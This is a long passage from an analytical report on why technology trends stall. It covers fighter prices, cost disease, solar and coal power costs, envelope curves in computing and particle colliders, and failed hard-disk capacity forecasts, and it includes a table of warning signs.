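Johnstone's *Augustine's Law* (2022) compares Augustine's forecast of fighter prices with the actual figures. The forecast for 2019 was 6.24 billion dollars per fighter, but the actual price was about 146 million. Since 1980 the price had grown by about 4 per cent a year instead of the forecast 15. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* presents the law as still in force, although the price it gives for an F-35 in 2016, 140 million dollars, is less than a tenth of what the law implied.

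Augustine had not adjusted for inflation, which accounts for part of the early rise. Johnstone, a cost estimator at Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, corrected for inflation and weight. Johnstone also compared the hundredth aircraft of each type, so that differences in production experience would not distort the result. The cost per pound still rose from 198 dollars in 1949 to 4,087 in 2019, or 4.4 per cent a year. Hartley (2020), in *Rising Costs*, also found that costs kept rising for almost all types of British military aircraft, at different rates.

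Complexity is one explanation for the rising cost of jet fighters, but buyers also chose to get more from each aircraft. Johnstone used a capability score that covers payload, range, speed and survivability, among other things. The average score rose about fivefold, from 3.9 for the first generation to 20.2 for the fourth. He estimated that the cost of a fighter of fixed weight rose about fourfold over the same generations. The extra capability therefore looks like fair value, though later fighters were also heavier, so their actual cost rose more. Augustine had claimed that cost tracked time more closely than it tracked performance. Johnstone found a strong correlation between cost and capability, but this does not fully refute Augustine, because cost and capability both rose over time.

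RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008) also points to government regulations and the customer's demands for stealth and lower weight. These demands can add complexity, since stealth constrains the shape, surface and engines at once. But complexity alone doesn't necessarily make a product more expensive. CSIS cites a 2009 Pentagon study which found that cars and integrated circuits had improved enormously with practically no increase in cost. It suggests that mergers among contractors, cost-plus contracts and the way the Pentagon sets requirements partly explain why fighters did not do the same.

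### Signs of growing complexity

Research effort per unit of progress is the easiest warning sign to measure, but it would have given false warnings in the chip industry, where it rose for more than forty years while density kept doubling. It is more useful for identifying trends that depend on growing budgets. Budget growth is then the figure to watch.

An analyst can also count the links between components in successive versions of a product. In the model, the learning rate should fall when the components that are slowest to improve gain more links to others, even if the total number of parts stays the same. The count has to use the same level of detail for every version, because a more detailed drawing can show more links even when the product hasn't become more complex.

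Integration and testing should take longer as the links between parts multiply. Fox, Boito and colleagues (2004) found in *Test and Evaluation Trends and Costs for Aircraft and Guided Weapons* that testing times and costs had risen largely in step with system complexity. Total development time was a much later sign of growing complexity. Augustine wrote in 1983 that development time had hardly changed in forty years, although aircraft costs had climbed throughout. It lengthened substantially only for fighters that entered service after 1990, and complexity was not the only cause. Budget cuts forced the F-22 programme to reschedule four times, and the F/A-18E/F took longer than older fighters despite reusing most of its predecessor's electronics.

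The gaps between generations of jet fighters were growing before the Cold War ended. By Johnstone's dates, the second generation came 7 years after the first, the third 8 years after that, and the fourth another 12 years later, in about 1977. The fifth came 34 years after the fourth. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Dangerous Dive in Aircraft Production* attributes a more than threefold drop in the number of new types to the cost of developing and building them. But the end of the Cold War also made new fighters less urgent, so the 34-year gap is weaker evidence that complexity slows progress than the earlier increase from 7 to 12 years.

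## How does the part that never gets cheaper come to dominate the cost?

The part of a product that improves most slowly eventually sets the pace for the whole, and complexity is only one reason a part may improve slowly. Some work takes about as many hours as it did decades ago, while the workers want wages that keep up with everyone else's. William Baumol and William Bowen described this problem in a 1966 study of the performing arts. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) turned it into a general theory of what economists now call cost disease.

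### Horn players and factory workers

Baumol divided the economy into progressive and nonprogressive activities. Making air conditioners is progressive, because buyers don't know or care how many hours of labour went into one, so the maker can keep reducing them. Performing a horn quintet is nonprogressive, because a half-hour piece takes two and a half hours of labour and few listeners would welcome hearing it with three players or at double speed.

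Suppose an hour of nonprogressive work always produces $a$ units, while an hour of progressive work produces $b e^{rt}$ units after $t$ years, where $r$ is the growth rate of productivity. If both pay the same hourly wage $W$, a unit costs $W/a$ in the first activity and $W/(b e^{rt})$ in the second. The ratio of the two costs is

$$\frac{C_1}{C_2} = \frac{b}{a}\,e^{rt}$$

When wages grow at the same rate in both activities, they cancel out, and the relative cost of the slow activity rises however fast wages grow. If factory productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, the cost of a concert relative to factory goods doubles about every 35 years. Helland and Tabarrok (2019), in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, estimate that a string quartet performance cost 23 times as much in 2010 as in 1826, a rise of about 1.7 per cent a year.

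On a chart of inflation-adjusted cost, this looks like a technology getting worse, although the players are as productive as ever. A listener whose wage has also risen 23-fold works no more hours than before to pay for the performance. A chart of labour hours per performance would be flat.

Baumol also showed that cost disease can slow a whole economy. If people keep buying concerts and air conditioners in the same proportions, a growing share of workers has to move into concerts. Overall growth then falls towards zero, even though factories keep improving at the old rate. Helland and Tabarrok cite an estimate that such shifts reduced American productivity growth between 2000 and 2015 from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent a year.

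### How much cost disease explains

Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested the theory on American industry data from 1948 to 2001. In industries with slow technical progress, relative prices clearly rose, and real output fell relative to that of other industries. Helland and Tabarrok found a similar link between slow productivity growth and rising prices in 139 industries from 1987 to 2016. Prices rose most where productivity grew slowly and many workers had been to college, which fits the theory because graduates' wages had risen the most.

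The link between slow productivity growth and rising prices is partly a product of how statisticians measure output. They calculate an industry's real output by dividing its sales by a price index. If hospitals get better and the index doesn't capture the improvement, it overstates the rise in prices, and the productivity figure is too low by the same amount. Such errors would make slow productivity growth and rising prices go together even without cost disease. Helland and Tabarrok accept that services are hard to measure but think the productivity gap between manufacturing and services is too large to be an error. Between 1950 and 2010, manufacturing productivity rose about sixfold relative to productivity in health, education and government services.

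They also found little sign that prices rose faster in more heavily regulated industries or in those with a few dominant firms. But their measure of regulation is based on the text of federal rules, so it misses state licensing and local building codes.

Cost disease usually explains only part of the rise in a sector's spending. American schools spent 2,311 dollars per pupil in 1950 and 12,673 in 2013, adjusted for inflation. Between 1980 and 2007 spending per pupil doubled, but the number of staff per hundred pupils also rose by 25 per cent. Cost disease can account for at most the rise in spending per member of staff, which was about 60 per cent, because employing more staff was a choice. Similarly, Robert Hall and Charles Jones argue that people sensibly spend a larger share of their income on health as they get richer. Helland and Tabarrok reply that this explains why people buy more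 care but not why its price keeps rising.

### The arithmetic inside one product

Cost disease also occurs within a single product if some of its parts improve quickly and others don't. Suppose a machine costs $100 to buy and install: $80 for hardware, which gets 20 per cent cheaper every year, and $20 for labour, which gets 1 per cent more expensive every year.

| Year | Hardware | Labour | Total | Change in total over the year | Labour's share |
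|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 | | 20% |
| 1 | 64.0 | 20.2 | 84.2 | −15.8% | 24% |
| 5 | 26.2 | 21.0 | 47.2 | −11.8% | 45% |
| 10 | 8.6 | 22.1 | 30.7 | −5.9% | 72% |
| 15 | 2.8 | 23.2 | 26.0 | −1.8% | 89% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 24.4 | 25.3 | +0.04% | 96% |

The total falls by about 16 per cent in the first year and 6 per cent in the tenth, and in the twentieth it starts to rise. Hardware progress never slowed. The yearly change in the total is an average of the changes in its parts, weighted by their shares at the start of the year:

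$$g = s_H\,g_H + s_L\,g_L$$

By the start of the tenth year, hardware is only a third of the cost, so a 20 per cent fall in its price takes less than 7 per cent off the total.

The slow part also limits how far the total can fall. If a share $s$ of today's cost stays fixed, cutting every other cost to zero reduces the total by a factor of $1/s$, the headroom. In year ten, labour's share is 72 per cent, so the headroom is 1.39 and the total can fall by at most 28 per cent. This happens even if labour gets no more expensive, as long as its cost falls more slowly than the hardware's. The same calculation would apply to research in which AI does most tasks and people do the rest.

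### Solar panels on American roofs

Home solar power in the United States has followed a similar path. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *U.S. Distributed Solar and Storage* (2025), the price of installed systems fell by 70 to 80 per cent over two decades, after inflation. Prices fell fastest until 2014, mainly because modules got cheaper. Since then they have fallen by only 10 to 20 cents per watt a year, and from 2023 to 2024 they hardly changed.

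The median home solar system cost 4.00 dollars per watt in 2024. Modules and inverters, which convert the panels' current for household use, made up about a fifth of this. The rest paid for mounting hardware and wiring, and for "soft costs" such as installation labour, permits, finding customers, loan fees, taxes and profit. If modules and inverters became 10 per cent cheaper every year and nothing else changed, the price of a system would fall by about 2 per cent in the first year. Even if modules and inverters were free, a system would still cost about 3.20 dollars per watt.

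Large solar farms provide a useful comparison because they also use silicon modules but need much less selling and roof work per watt. Ramasamy, Zuboy and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting 15 Years of Reductions in U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System Costs*, estimate that module prices fell by roughly 90 per cent between 2010 and 2024. The cost of a solar farm fell by 83 per cent, but that of a home system fell by only 65 per cent. They warn that their methods changed over the period and that the early estimates covered soft costs in less detail. The gap is still large in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Solar Photovoltaic System Cost Benchmarks* for early 2025, which give 1.12 dollars per watt for a solar farm and 2.95 for a home system, both without batteries. (The benchmarks leave out loan fees and roof repairs, which many reported prices include.)

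Rising wages explain only part of this. In the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory data, the median system bought with a loan cost $1.20 per watt more than the median system bought with cash. This gap had doubled since 2017 and was larger than the cost of the modules and inverters together. Loan fees probably account for much of it, and they have little to do with installation time. Soft costs and the cost of mounting hardware have also fallen, and since 2014 they have accounted for most of the fall in prices. They came to dominate because module prices had fallen so much further.

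The measured size of the slow part also depends on how costs are classified. pv magazine USA (2025) reported a survey of installers by the comparison site EnergySage that put soft costs at only 28 per cent of the total. The survey grouped installation labour with equipment, which together came to 55 per cent, and counted the remaining 17 per cent as profit. An analyst who compared this survey with the laboratory's figure could easily mistake the difference in definitions for a change in the industry.

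### The fuel floor of coal power

The slow part can be a raw material instead of labour. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik divided the cost of American coal power since 1882 into fuel, construction and operation. The fuel cost of each unit of electricity is

$$\text{fuel cost} = \frac{\text{price of coal} + \text{transport}}{\text{energy in the coal} \times \text{efficiency of the plant}}$$

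Between 1902 and 1970 the total cost of coal power fell by 90 per cent. More than half of the fall came from improved efficiency, which rose from below 3 per cent in the earliest plants to about a third around 1960 and then levelled off. A second tenfold gain is impossible because efficiency cannot exceed 100 per cent. A rise from 33 to 43 per cent would reduce the fuel cost by only 23 per cent.

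Once efficiency stopped rising, the fuel cost depended mostly on the price of coal, which had no clear trend in more than a century of data. McNerney and his coauthors attribute this to coal being traded. If everyone knew its price would rise steeply, traders would buy and store it now, which would raise the price immediately. The researchers admit it is curious that better mining and growing scarcity balanced each other for so long.

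Farmer and Lafond put fuel at about 40 per cent of the cost of coal power. Even if everything else were free, the total would fall by only 60 per cent, or 1.3 halvings. Between 1902 and 1970 it halved 3.3 times. The minimum set by fuel can also rise. From 1968 to 1978, higher coal prices alone raised the cost of generation by 64 per cent.

The long-term reversal after 1970, however, was almost entirely due to capital costs rather than fuel. Coal power cost 57 per cent more in 2006 than in 1970. The cost of building a plant doubled between 1970 and 1987, partly because new laws required pollution controls. We can use the fuel floor to forecast how little the cost of power would fall if plants started getting cheaper again.

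### Why subways cost more in some countries

Building a subway takes a great deal of labour, so cost disease can help to explain why a line costs more than it did fifty years ago. It can't explain why costs differ so much between rich countries today. Helland and Tabarrok report that a line in New York or Los Angeles costs 2 to 10 times as much as one in other developed countries. Wages have risen in all of those countries, so cost disease should have made subways more expensive in all of them.

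Differences in wages are also too small to account for the gap. If labour is half the cost of a line in one city, a city that pays twice the wages will spend 50 per cent more on a line built in the same way. A tenfold difference requires more hours, more materials or a different design. Cost disease raises the price of an hour's work, but at American nuclear sites a large part of the problem was that the same work took more hours.

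Helland and Tabarrok blame union contracts that require inefficient staffing and methods, and a legal system that gives many people a chance to block a project. Their evidence is indirect. House building is less unionised and less centralised, and its real cost has risen by only about 40 per cent since 1950. They add that American cities keep using old subways because new ones cost so much, while people have kept buying more education and health care despite rising prices. This second argument is weaker, because Baumol expected people to buy less of some slow-improving services as they became more expensive.

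### Forecasting by component

The warning sign of this kind of stall is that slow-improving items make up a larger share of the cost every year. In the example of the 100-dollar machine, labour's share passes half in year six, when the total cost is still falling by more than 10 per cent a year.

By year five the total cost has fallen from 100 dollars to 47, or about 14 per cent a year. Extending that trend gives a cost of 5 dollars in year 20, although labour alone already costs 21 in year five. Forecasting each component separately gives the correct figure, 25 dollars, if both trends continue, and is fairly robust if they don't. If hardware costs fall by only 10 per cent a year after year five, half the earlier rate, the total in year 20 is about 30 dollars. The component forecast is then 15 per cent too low, while the forecast from the total is about a sixth of the actual cost.

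A cost breakdown can also provide a warning much sooner than price data. Because prices are noisy, it can take decades to confirm that their rate of decline has halved, as it would for solar modules. Calculating how much a further fall in hardware prices can reduce the total cost takes only one year's accounts.

The sign is misleading if someone finds a way around the slow part. Helland and Tabarrok point out that machines now wash dishes that people used to wash. They also describe a hall of computers at Virginia Tech where 8,000 students a year take introductory mathematics with only a few instructors, and more of them pass than before. Progress in the fast part can also shrink the slow part. The typical home solar module converted 13.0 per cent of sunlight into electricity in 2003 and 20.9 per cent in 2024, so installers now cover 38 per cent less roof for each watt. A forecast that assumes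 labour per watt doesn't depend on the module would miss the labour this saves.

Forecasters also need a cost history for each component, which often doesn't exist. Farmer and Lafond could forecast the price of solar modules but not the full cost of solar power, because they lacked consistent records for the rest of the system. And a cost breakdown covers only costs that already exist. In 1965 an analyst of coal power could have seen that efficiency, the largest source of past savings, had stopped improving while the total cost was still falling. But the accounts would not have included the sulphur scrubbers that later added about 15 per cent to the cost of a plant.

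## Can an overall trend outlive the technologies that carried it?

A forecast based on the parts of today's technology leaves out whatever might replace it. A 1950 forecast of artificial light based on the limits of lamps would have missed the laser. Some forecasters think replacements arrive so regularly that it is safer to extend an overall trend than the trend of any single technology within it.

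### Envelope curves

Suppose several technologies perform the same function one after another, each following its own S-curve. A smooth line that touches all these S-curves from above is their envelope. If each technology has a ceiling $q$ times higher than the last, and a new one takes over every $T$ years, the envelope grows at the logarithmic rate

$$g = \frac{\ln q}{T}$$

If a new technology arrives every 13 years and raises the ceiling tenfold, $g$ is 0.18, or about 19 per cent a year. If one arrived only every 26 years, $g$ would halve, even though each would still raise the ceiling tenfold.

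Robert Ayres, a physicist turned economist, promoted envelope forecasting in the 1960s. His main argument, as he recalls in *Turning Point* (2006), was that the economy has a lot of inertia, so past trends are more likely to continue than to break. By 2006 he thought there were serious objections to still expecting this of economic growth. Inertia is also an odd reason to expect a successor technology, since an industry with a lot invested in one technology may be slow to adopt the next.

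In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) claimed that a method gives exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and that a new approach then takes over. His main evidence was the speed per 1,000 dollars of 49 famous calculators and computers, from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected chip printing to stop getting finer by 2019, and computing to keep improving regardless. Like many others, he predicted the end of optical lithography too early.

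### Seven kinds of computing

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, tested the long trend using data on 253 devices. The cost of a given amount of computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, but nearly all of the fall came after a sharp break around 1944. Before 1945 the cost fell by 0.6 per cent a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

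This is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's smooth curve. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 gives an improvement of about 10,000-fold, while Nordhaus's rates give about 12-fold. Nordhaus warns that his early figures may contain large errors, and famous machines were probably better than typical ones. Still, the early part of the curve depends heavily on the choice of machines.

After the war the trend was real but uneven. The table converts Nordhaus's estimates to ordinary percentages.

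| Period | Main technology | Yearly fall in cost | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | Vacuum tubes | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–65 | Tubes, then transistors | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–75 | Transistors | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–85 | Transistors, then microprocessors | 19% | 39 months |
| 1985–95 | Microprocessors | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 46% | 14 months |

Extending the 1945–65 trend would have given a cost forecast about 20 times too low for 1985 and about six times too high for 2005. The second error is small given that the cost fell more than 200-million-fold between 1965 and 2005, but the first would have ruined a business plan. Nordhaus could not explain the period of slower decline.

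The dates also suggest that not every technology reached its limits before the next took over. In Nordhaus's data, relay computers span only 1939 to 1944, and the first tube machines had appeared by 1942. Relays had hardly had time to reach their limits, but tubes replaced them because they were much faster. Transistor computers arrived in 1956, five years before the last tube machines.

Planning may help a trend continue through such changes. Kevin Kelly's essay *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, published on The Technium, quotes the engineer Carver Mead, who thought Moore's law was "about human belief". Kelly disagrees, because some of these trends began long before anyone noticed them. But his own account of disk drives supports Mead, because the pace of improvement depended on what companies were willing to spend. For about 35 years IBM raised storage density by some 25 per cent a year, a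 pace that protected its profits. When rivals improved faster, IBM set a new target of 60 per cent, and by the late 1990s the rate was above 100 per cent.

### What parallel chips kept and lost

Nordhaus's series ends in 2006, soon after heat had stopped clock speeds from rising. Computing power had grown about 10 per cent a year faster than clock speed since 1938, which compounds to a roughly 900-fold difference, so faster clocks were never the only source of the growth. Chipmakers now put several processors, or cores, on each chip.

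Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide. If a share $p$ of the work can be divided among $n$ cores and the rest has to be done in order, the program runs faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. On 16 cores, a program runs almost 14 times as fast if $p$ is 99 per cent, 6.4 times as fast if $p$ is 90 per cent, and 1.9 times as fast if $p$ is 50 per cent. Even with unlimited cores, a program with $p$ of 50 per cent can at most double its speed. The undivided work limits the speedup in the same way that installation labour limits how far the price of a solar roof can fall.

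Graphics, weather simulation and neural network training can be split into parts that run at the same time, so their users hardly noticed a stall, but other users did. Until about 2004, an old program ran much faster on a new computer without any changes. After that, somebody usually had to rewrite it to get the full benefit, and some programs cannot be split because each step needs the result of the one before. Operations per dollar kept rising steeply, while the speed of a single chain of steps rose slowly. Whether the trend survived depends on which of these is used to measure it.

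### The Livingston chart

The overall trend in particle accelerators was as impressive as the one in computers. One of Ernest Lawrence's early cyclotrons gave protons an energy of 1.22 million electronvolts. Almost 90 years later, according to *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018), the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reached 6.5 trillion electronvolts (6.5 TeV), about five million times as much.

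The physicist Stanley Livingston drew the chart that shows this growth. Wolfgang Panofsky (1983) updated it in *From Accelerators to Storage Rings to ?* and explained that each technology had reached its practical limit in turn. Electrostatic generators gave way to cyclotrons, and cyclotrons to synchrotrons, which raise their magnetic field as the particles speed up. Then physicists began colliding two beams head-on. A proton with an energy of 7 TeV that hits a stationary proton makes only about 0.12 TeV available for creating new particles, but two such protons colliding head-on provide 14 TeV.

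Shiltsev and Zimmermann (2020), in *Modern and Future Colliders*, find that collision energy rose about tenfold per decade until the early 1990s. The Tevatron, an American collider that started in 1987, reached about 2 TeV. The LHC started 22 years later and had reached 13 TeV by 2020, less than seven times the Tevatron's energy. At the old pace, energy would have risen about 160-fold in those 22 years. The energy record for electron-positron colliders has not changed since 2000, partly because physicists chose to build lower-energy machines that produce rare particles in large numbers.

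Experts disagreed about whether the LHC was on the trend. In the 1990s, *High Energy Colliders* predicted that it would continue the trend "almost exactly". Bruce King, in *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale*, fitted his own line, in which energy rose tenfold every 13 years, and calculated that a machine due in 2005 needed 42 TeV to stay on it. The same line gives about 1,700 TeV for 2026. King described a plausible scenario, not a forecast, in which a 200–400 TeV collider would catch up with the trend by 2018, but nobody built one.

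The trend slowed because each step had become one enormous project. The cost per unit of collision energy fell 200-fold between CERN's Proton Synchrotron of 1959 and the LHC, but the energy rose nearly 2,000-fold, so the price of a machine rose about tenfold. Colliders were easy to cancel because they were "often at the brink of financial and political affordability", as Shiltsev and Zimmermann write. The United States abandoned one in 1983 and the much larger Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, and Russia abandoned another in the early 1990s.

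Panofsky had foreseen this in 1983. The trend on the chart had continued because cost per unit of energy kept falling, but no known technology seemed likely to lower it further as machines grew. Cost would rise in proportion to energy for proton colliders, and with the square of energy for many other designs. Supporters of a proposed machine with 20 TeV beams thought it would cost 750 million dollars. Panofsky used a figure of 500 dollars per million electronvolts, based on recent experience, which put the cost at 10 billion dollars. He doubted that anyone could afford such a leap. The Super Collider was designed for 20 TeV beams, and its estimated cost had passed 10 billion dollars by the time Congress cancelled it.

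Panofsky thought the next generation of machines looked practical, and expected the trouble he had warned of to come with "the generation after next". He also guessed that CERN would put a proton ring in the tunnel of its planned electron collider, as it later did with the LHC. But he recalled a similar argument that had failed. Near the end of the Second World War, Luis Alvarez reasoned that all future proton machines would be straight, because the cost of cyclotrons rose with the cube of their energy and that of straight accelerators only in proportion to it. Designers of circular machines then found cheaper ways to control the beam.

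The LHC's planned successor still needs funding. *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (Canelli, 2026) reports that CERN's council chose the 91-kilometre Future Circular Collider in May. Its first stage would collide electrons and positrons. CERN's *Feasibility Study for the Future Circular Collider is now finalized* puts the cost of that stage at 15 billion Swiss francs over 12 years. That is 1.25 billion a year, more than the laboratory's annual budget of about 1.15 billion around 2020. In October, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) still described difficult funding talks ahead. A proton collider of more than 80 TeV would follow in the 2070s, about six decades later than King's line would place it.

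Fusion research has a similar history. The triple product is the density of the fuel multiplied by its temperature and by the time it holds its heat. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (2025) lists measurements from tokamaks, which are ring-shaped magnetic machines. In these measurements, the triple product rose about 1,200-fold between 1969 and 1978 and roughly another sixtyfold by 1996, when a Japanese tokamak set a record that stood for at least 25 years. The next big step, ITER in France, is a single international project still under construction. Laser fusion, a different approach, produced more energy in 2022 than the lasers delivered to the fuel. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, consider the triple product only one of many equally important factors in whether fusion will become commercially viable.

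### Extrapolating speed

In 1953 the US Air Force plotted the top speed of aircraft over time, starting with the Wright brothers. According to Kelly, who takes the story from a book by Damien Broderick, the curve implied that vehicles could reach orbital speed within four years and the Moon soon afterwards. Sputnik went into orbit in 1957, and astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

The forecast is weaker evidence for extrapolating curves than it seems. Kelly gives speeds of 6.8 km/h in 1903 and 1,215 km/h in 1953. A straight line through these points on a logarithmic chart reaches orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, in 1983. Starting instead from 60 km/h in 1905 delays that to 2003. The Air Force must have used a steeper curve, perhaps by including rockets, which had already flown several times faster than any aircraft. If so, the forecast depended on knowing that a successor to aircraft existed.

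In 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached almost 40,000 km/h. If speeds had kept rising at the pace of 1953–69, people would have reached the speed of light by about 2016, but nobody beat the Apollo record for the next half-century. Uncrewed probes have gone much faster by falling towards the Sun. In a later post on The Technium, Kelly reports a speaker's calculation that vehicles could reach light speed by 2060 if tenfold increases resumed, and comments that "Not every log curve continues".

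Ordinary travel followed a similar pattern. Do the Math's *Ruthless Extrapolation* charts the time to cross the Atlantic, which fell from about two months under sail to a few hours by Concorde. After Concorde retired in 2003, the fastest scheduled crossing took about twice as long.

### Curves drawn through the winners

People draw envelopes in hindsight, through the technologies that succeeded. In 1950 nobody knew which of the rival designs for a faster computer would end up on Kurzweil's chart. People also tend to draw envelopes for functions that several technologies have served in turn, because a function served by only one technology has a single S-curve and no envelope.

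Suppose a successor technology arrives in time at 70 per cent of handovers. Of a hundred functions, about 24 would get through four handovers in a row, as computing did on Kurzweil's chart. A book about those 24 would make succession look inevitable, yet each would have a 30 per cent chance of failing at the fifth. The true rate is unknown, because nobody has listed the functions first and then counted how often a successor arrived in time.

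An analyst can also make an envelope appear to continue by redefining the function it tracks. If single processors stop getting faster, for example, the analyst can switch to operations per dollar. A fair test requires choosing the metric in advance, as in Livingston's chart.

### When a successor takes over

These cases suggest some conditions that an analyst could check beforehand. The most important is a successor that already works when the old technology stalls. If the old technology stops at a performance of $P_{\text{old}}$, and its successor stands at $P_{\text{new}}$ and improves at a logarithmic rate $g_{\text{new}}$, the aggregate trend stays flat for

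$$\frac{\ln(P_{\text{old}}/P_{\text{new}})}{g_{\text{new}}}$$

years. A successor that performs a tenth as well and improves by 50 per cent a year takes less than six years to catch up. At 5 per cent a year it takes 47. The same calculation works for any candidate with a measured record, including new training methods in AI. It does not work for ideas without one. Panofsky called an economical laser-driven accelerator "only a hope, not an expectation" in 1983, and no such machine has replaced the big rings since.

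Buyers also have to accept that the successor is good at different things from the technology it replaces. People who train neural networks accepted this with parallel chips, but people who run older software did so only partly. Most airline passengers did not accept it with Concorde, which used a lot of fuel. An analyst can check whether anyone already buys the new technology for its own strengths, as the military did with early integrated circuits.

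Each step must also be small enough for somebody to fund. A chipmaker can pay for the next generation of chips from sales of the current one, but a collider earns no money towards its successor. Panofsky noticed that expensive prototypes that do little physics also compete for money with the machines used for research. Physicists had rarely needed large prototypes before, because most machines that tested a new principle were also useful for research. The price of the next step as a share of the field's yearly budget is easy to calculate, and for colliders it rose for decades before the trend slowed.

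A technology that fails these tests is likely to reach a plateau, but the tests are little help in predicting how long the plateau will last. Lamps reached a plateau in 1943, when nobody could have known that the laser would arrive 17 years later.

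## Which warning signs were visible beforehand, and how often do such signs mislead?

The table lists fourteen of the cases discussed so far. "Visible by" gives the time by which an informed outsider could have found the sign. This test is generous, because to predict the stall the outsider would also have had to know that the sign mattered.

| Case | Main cause, real or supposed | Sign | Visible by | Forecast at the time | Outcome |
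|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor clock speed | Heat and leakage | Voltage, cycle length and cooling neared their limits together | 2001 | 20–30 GHz in 2010 | Levelled off near 4 GHz |
| Steam plant efficiency | Strength of steel | Steam temperatures stopped rising | 1957 | Most managers saw no serious problem | Plateau from about 1960 |
| Optical lithography | Limits of lenses and light | Less than one halving of feature size seemed left | 1977 | Replacement before 1990 | False alarm |
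| Crop yields | Farms near a practical ceiling | Narrowing yield gap | 2000 | Often compound growth | Stagnation more likely where the gap had narrowed |
| Airliner speed | Low value of time saved, fuel costs | Each gain in speed saved less time | 1960s | Supersonic aircraft would take over long routes | Still about 900 km/h |
| 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch disk drives | Overshoot | Newcomers sold smaller drives | 1990s | 1.8-inch drives would win | False alarm |
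| Drugs per research dollar | Cheap old drugs, regulation, weak laboratory tests | Falling ratio | About 1980 | An end to new drugs (1982), a golden age (1997) | Fell until 2010, then flat or slightly up |
| US reactor costs | Safety rules, low productivity on site | Rising indirect costs | 1988 | Costs would fall with practice | Costs rose |
| Rocket launch costs | Government buyers who cared little about price | Buyers paid more than the cheapest rockets cost | 1970s | 400–600 dollars per kg by the 1980s | Flat for two decades |
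| Transistor density | Research getting harder | Effort grew every decade | 1970s | Some people expected an early end | False alarm for over 40 years |
| Fighter prices | Complexity, buyers' demands | Price rose fourfold per decade | 1979 | One aircraft for the whole budget in 2054 | Rose far more slowly |
| US home solar prices | Labour, fees and other soft costs | Modules became a small share of the price | 2014 | – | Decline slowed |
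| Solar module prices | Expensive materials | Prices rose for several years | Before 2009 | A short-lived rise | False alarm |
| Collider energy | Price of each new machine | The next step outgrew budgets | 1983 | Trouble after the next generation | Growth slowed in the 1990s |

In several rows the sign appeared only after the stall had begun. Drug productivity had been falling for thirty years by 1980, and reactor costs were rising well before 1988. Where a sign did come first, it was usually in a quantity the trend metric depended on, such as voltage, steam temperature or the price of the next machine, while the metric itself still looked healthy.

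### The forty-terabyte disk

The capacity and price of hard disks make a good test, because several causes acted at once and specialists left forecasts with dates. *After Hard Drives* (Kryder and Kim, 2009) compared disks with 13 technologies that might replace them. Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, and Kim assumed that areal density, the number of bits per square inch of disk, would keep growing by about 40 per cent a year. At that rate, a small two-disk drive would hold about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about 40 dollars, or one dollar per terabyte.

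Disk storage cost about 27 dollars per terabyte in 2020, according to storage engineer David Rosenthal's *Storage Media Update* (DSHR's Blog, 2020). *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report on the study, gives the forecast capacity as 14 terabytes instead of 40. Even with the 14-terabyte figure, the forecast price was about a ninth of the actual price.

Lafond and colleagues point out that nobody can call a forecast error large or small without knowing what error to expect. The random-walk formula from the start of this report gives a rough estimate. If disk prices were as noisy as memory-chip prices, and Kryder and Kim had twenty years of data, the typical error over eleven years would be a factor of about 4.8. A 27-fold error in that direction would happen by chance about once in fifty times, so the trend had probably changed.

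The error was visible early. The Register (2014) reported that small drives held 500 to 600 gigabytes per disk, so a two-disk drive held little more than one terabyte. It needed to hold about five terabytes by then to be on course for 40 terabytes in 2020.

Since then, Lauhoff and Shahidi (2026), in *Data Storage Trends*, have compared disks with flash memory and tape. Their figures for 2012 to 2025 are:

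| Medium | Density, change per year | Cost per terabyte, change per year | Cost per terabyte in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash memory | +31% | −17% | About 70 dollars |
| Hard disk | +8.5% | −13% | 15 dollars |
| Tape | +19% | −14% | 2 dollars |

Disk density rose about threefold over those 13 years, whereas growth of 40 per cent a year would have raised it almost eightyfold. If disk costs keep falling by 13 per cent a year, they will reach one dollar per terabyte in the mid-2040s.

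Kryder and Kim were right about their main question, since disks were still much cheaper than flash in 2020. But they were right partly because two of their errors offset each other. They expected disks to improve much faster than they did, and flash to reach its technical limits before 2020. Flash makers got around the limit on shrinking memory cells by stacking the cells in layers, and by 2020 one manufacturer was selling chips with 176 layers.

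In *Technology Roadmap Comparisons for TAPE, HDD, and NAND Flash* (2012), Fontana, Decad and Hetzler expected tape density to grow faster than disk or flash density, because tape bits were still large while disk and flash were approaching the smallest features that manufacturers could print. Tape density did grow faster than disk density, but not faster than flash density.

### Five possible causes

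A disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains. Denser storage needs smaller grains, because a bit made of too few grains gives a noisy signal. But heat can reverse a small grain's magnetisation. The average time before this happens is roughly

$$\tau = \tau_0 \, e^{KV/kT}$$

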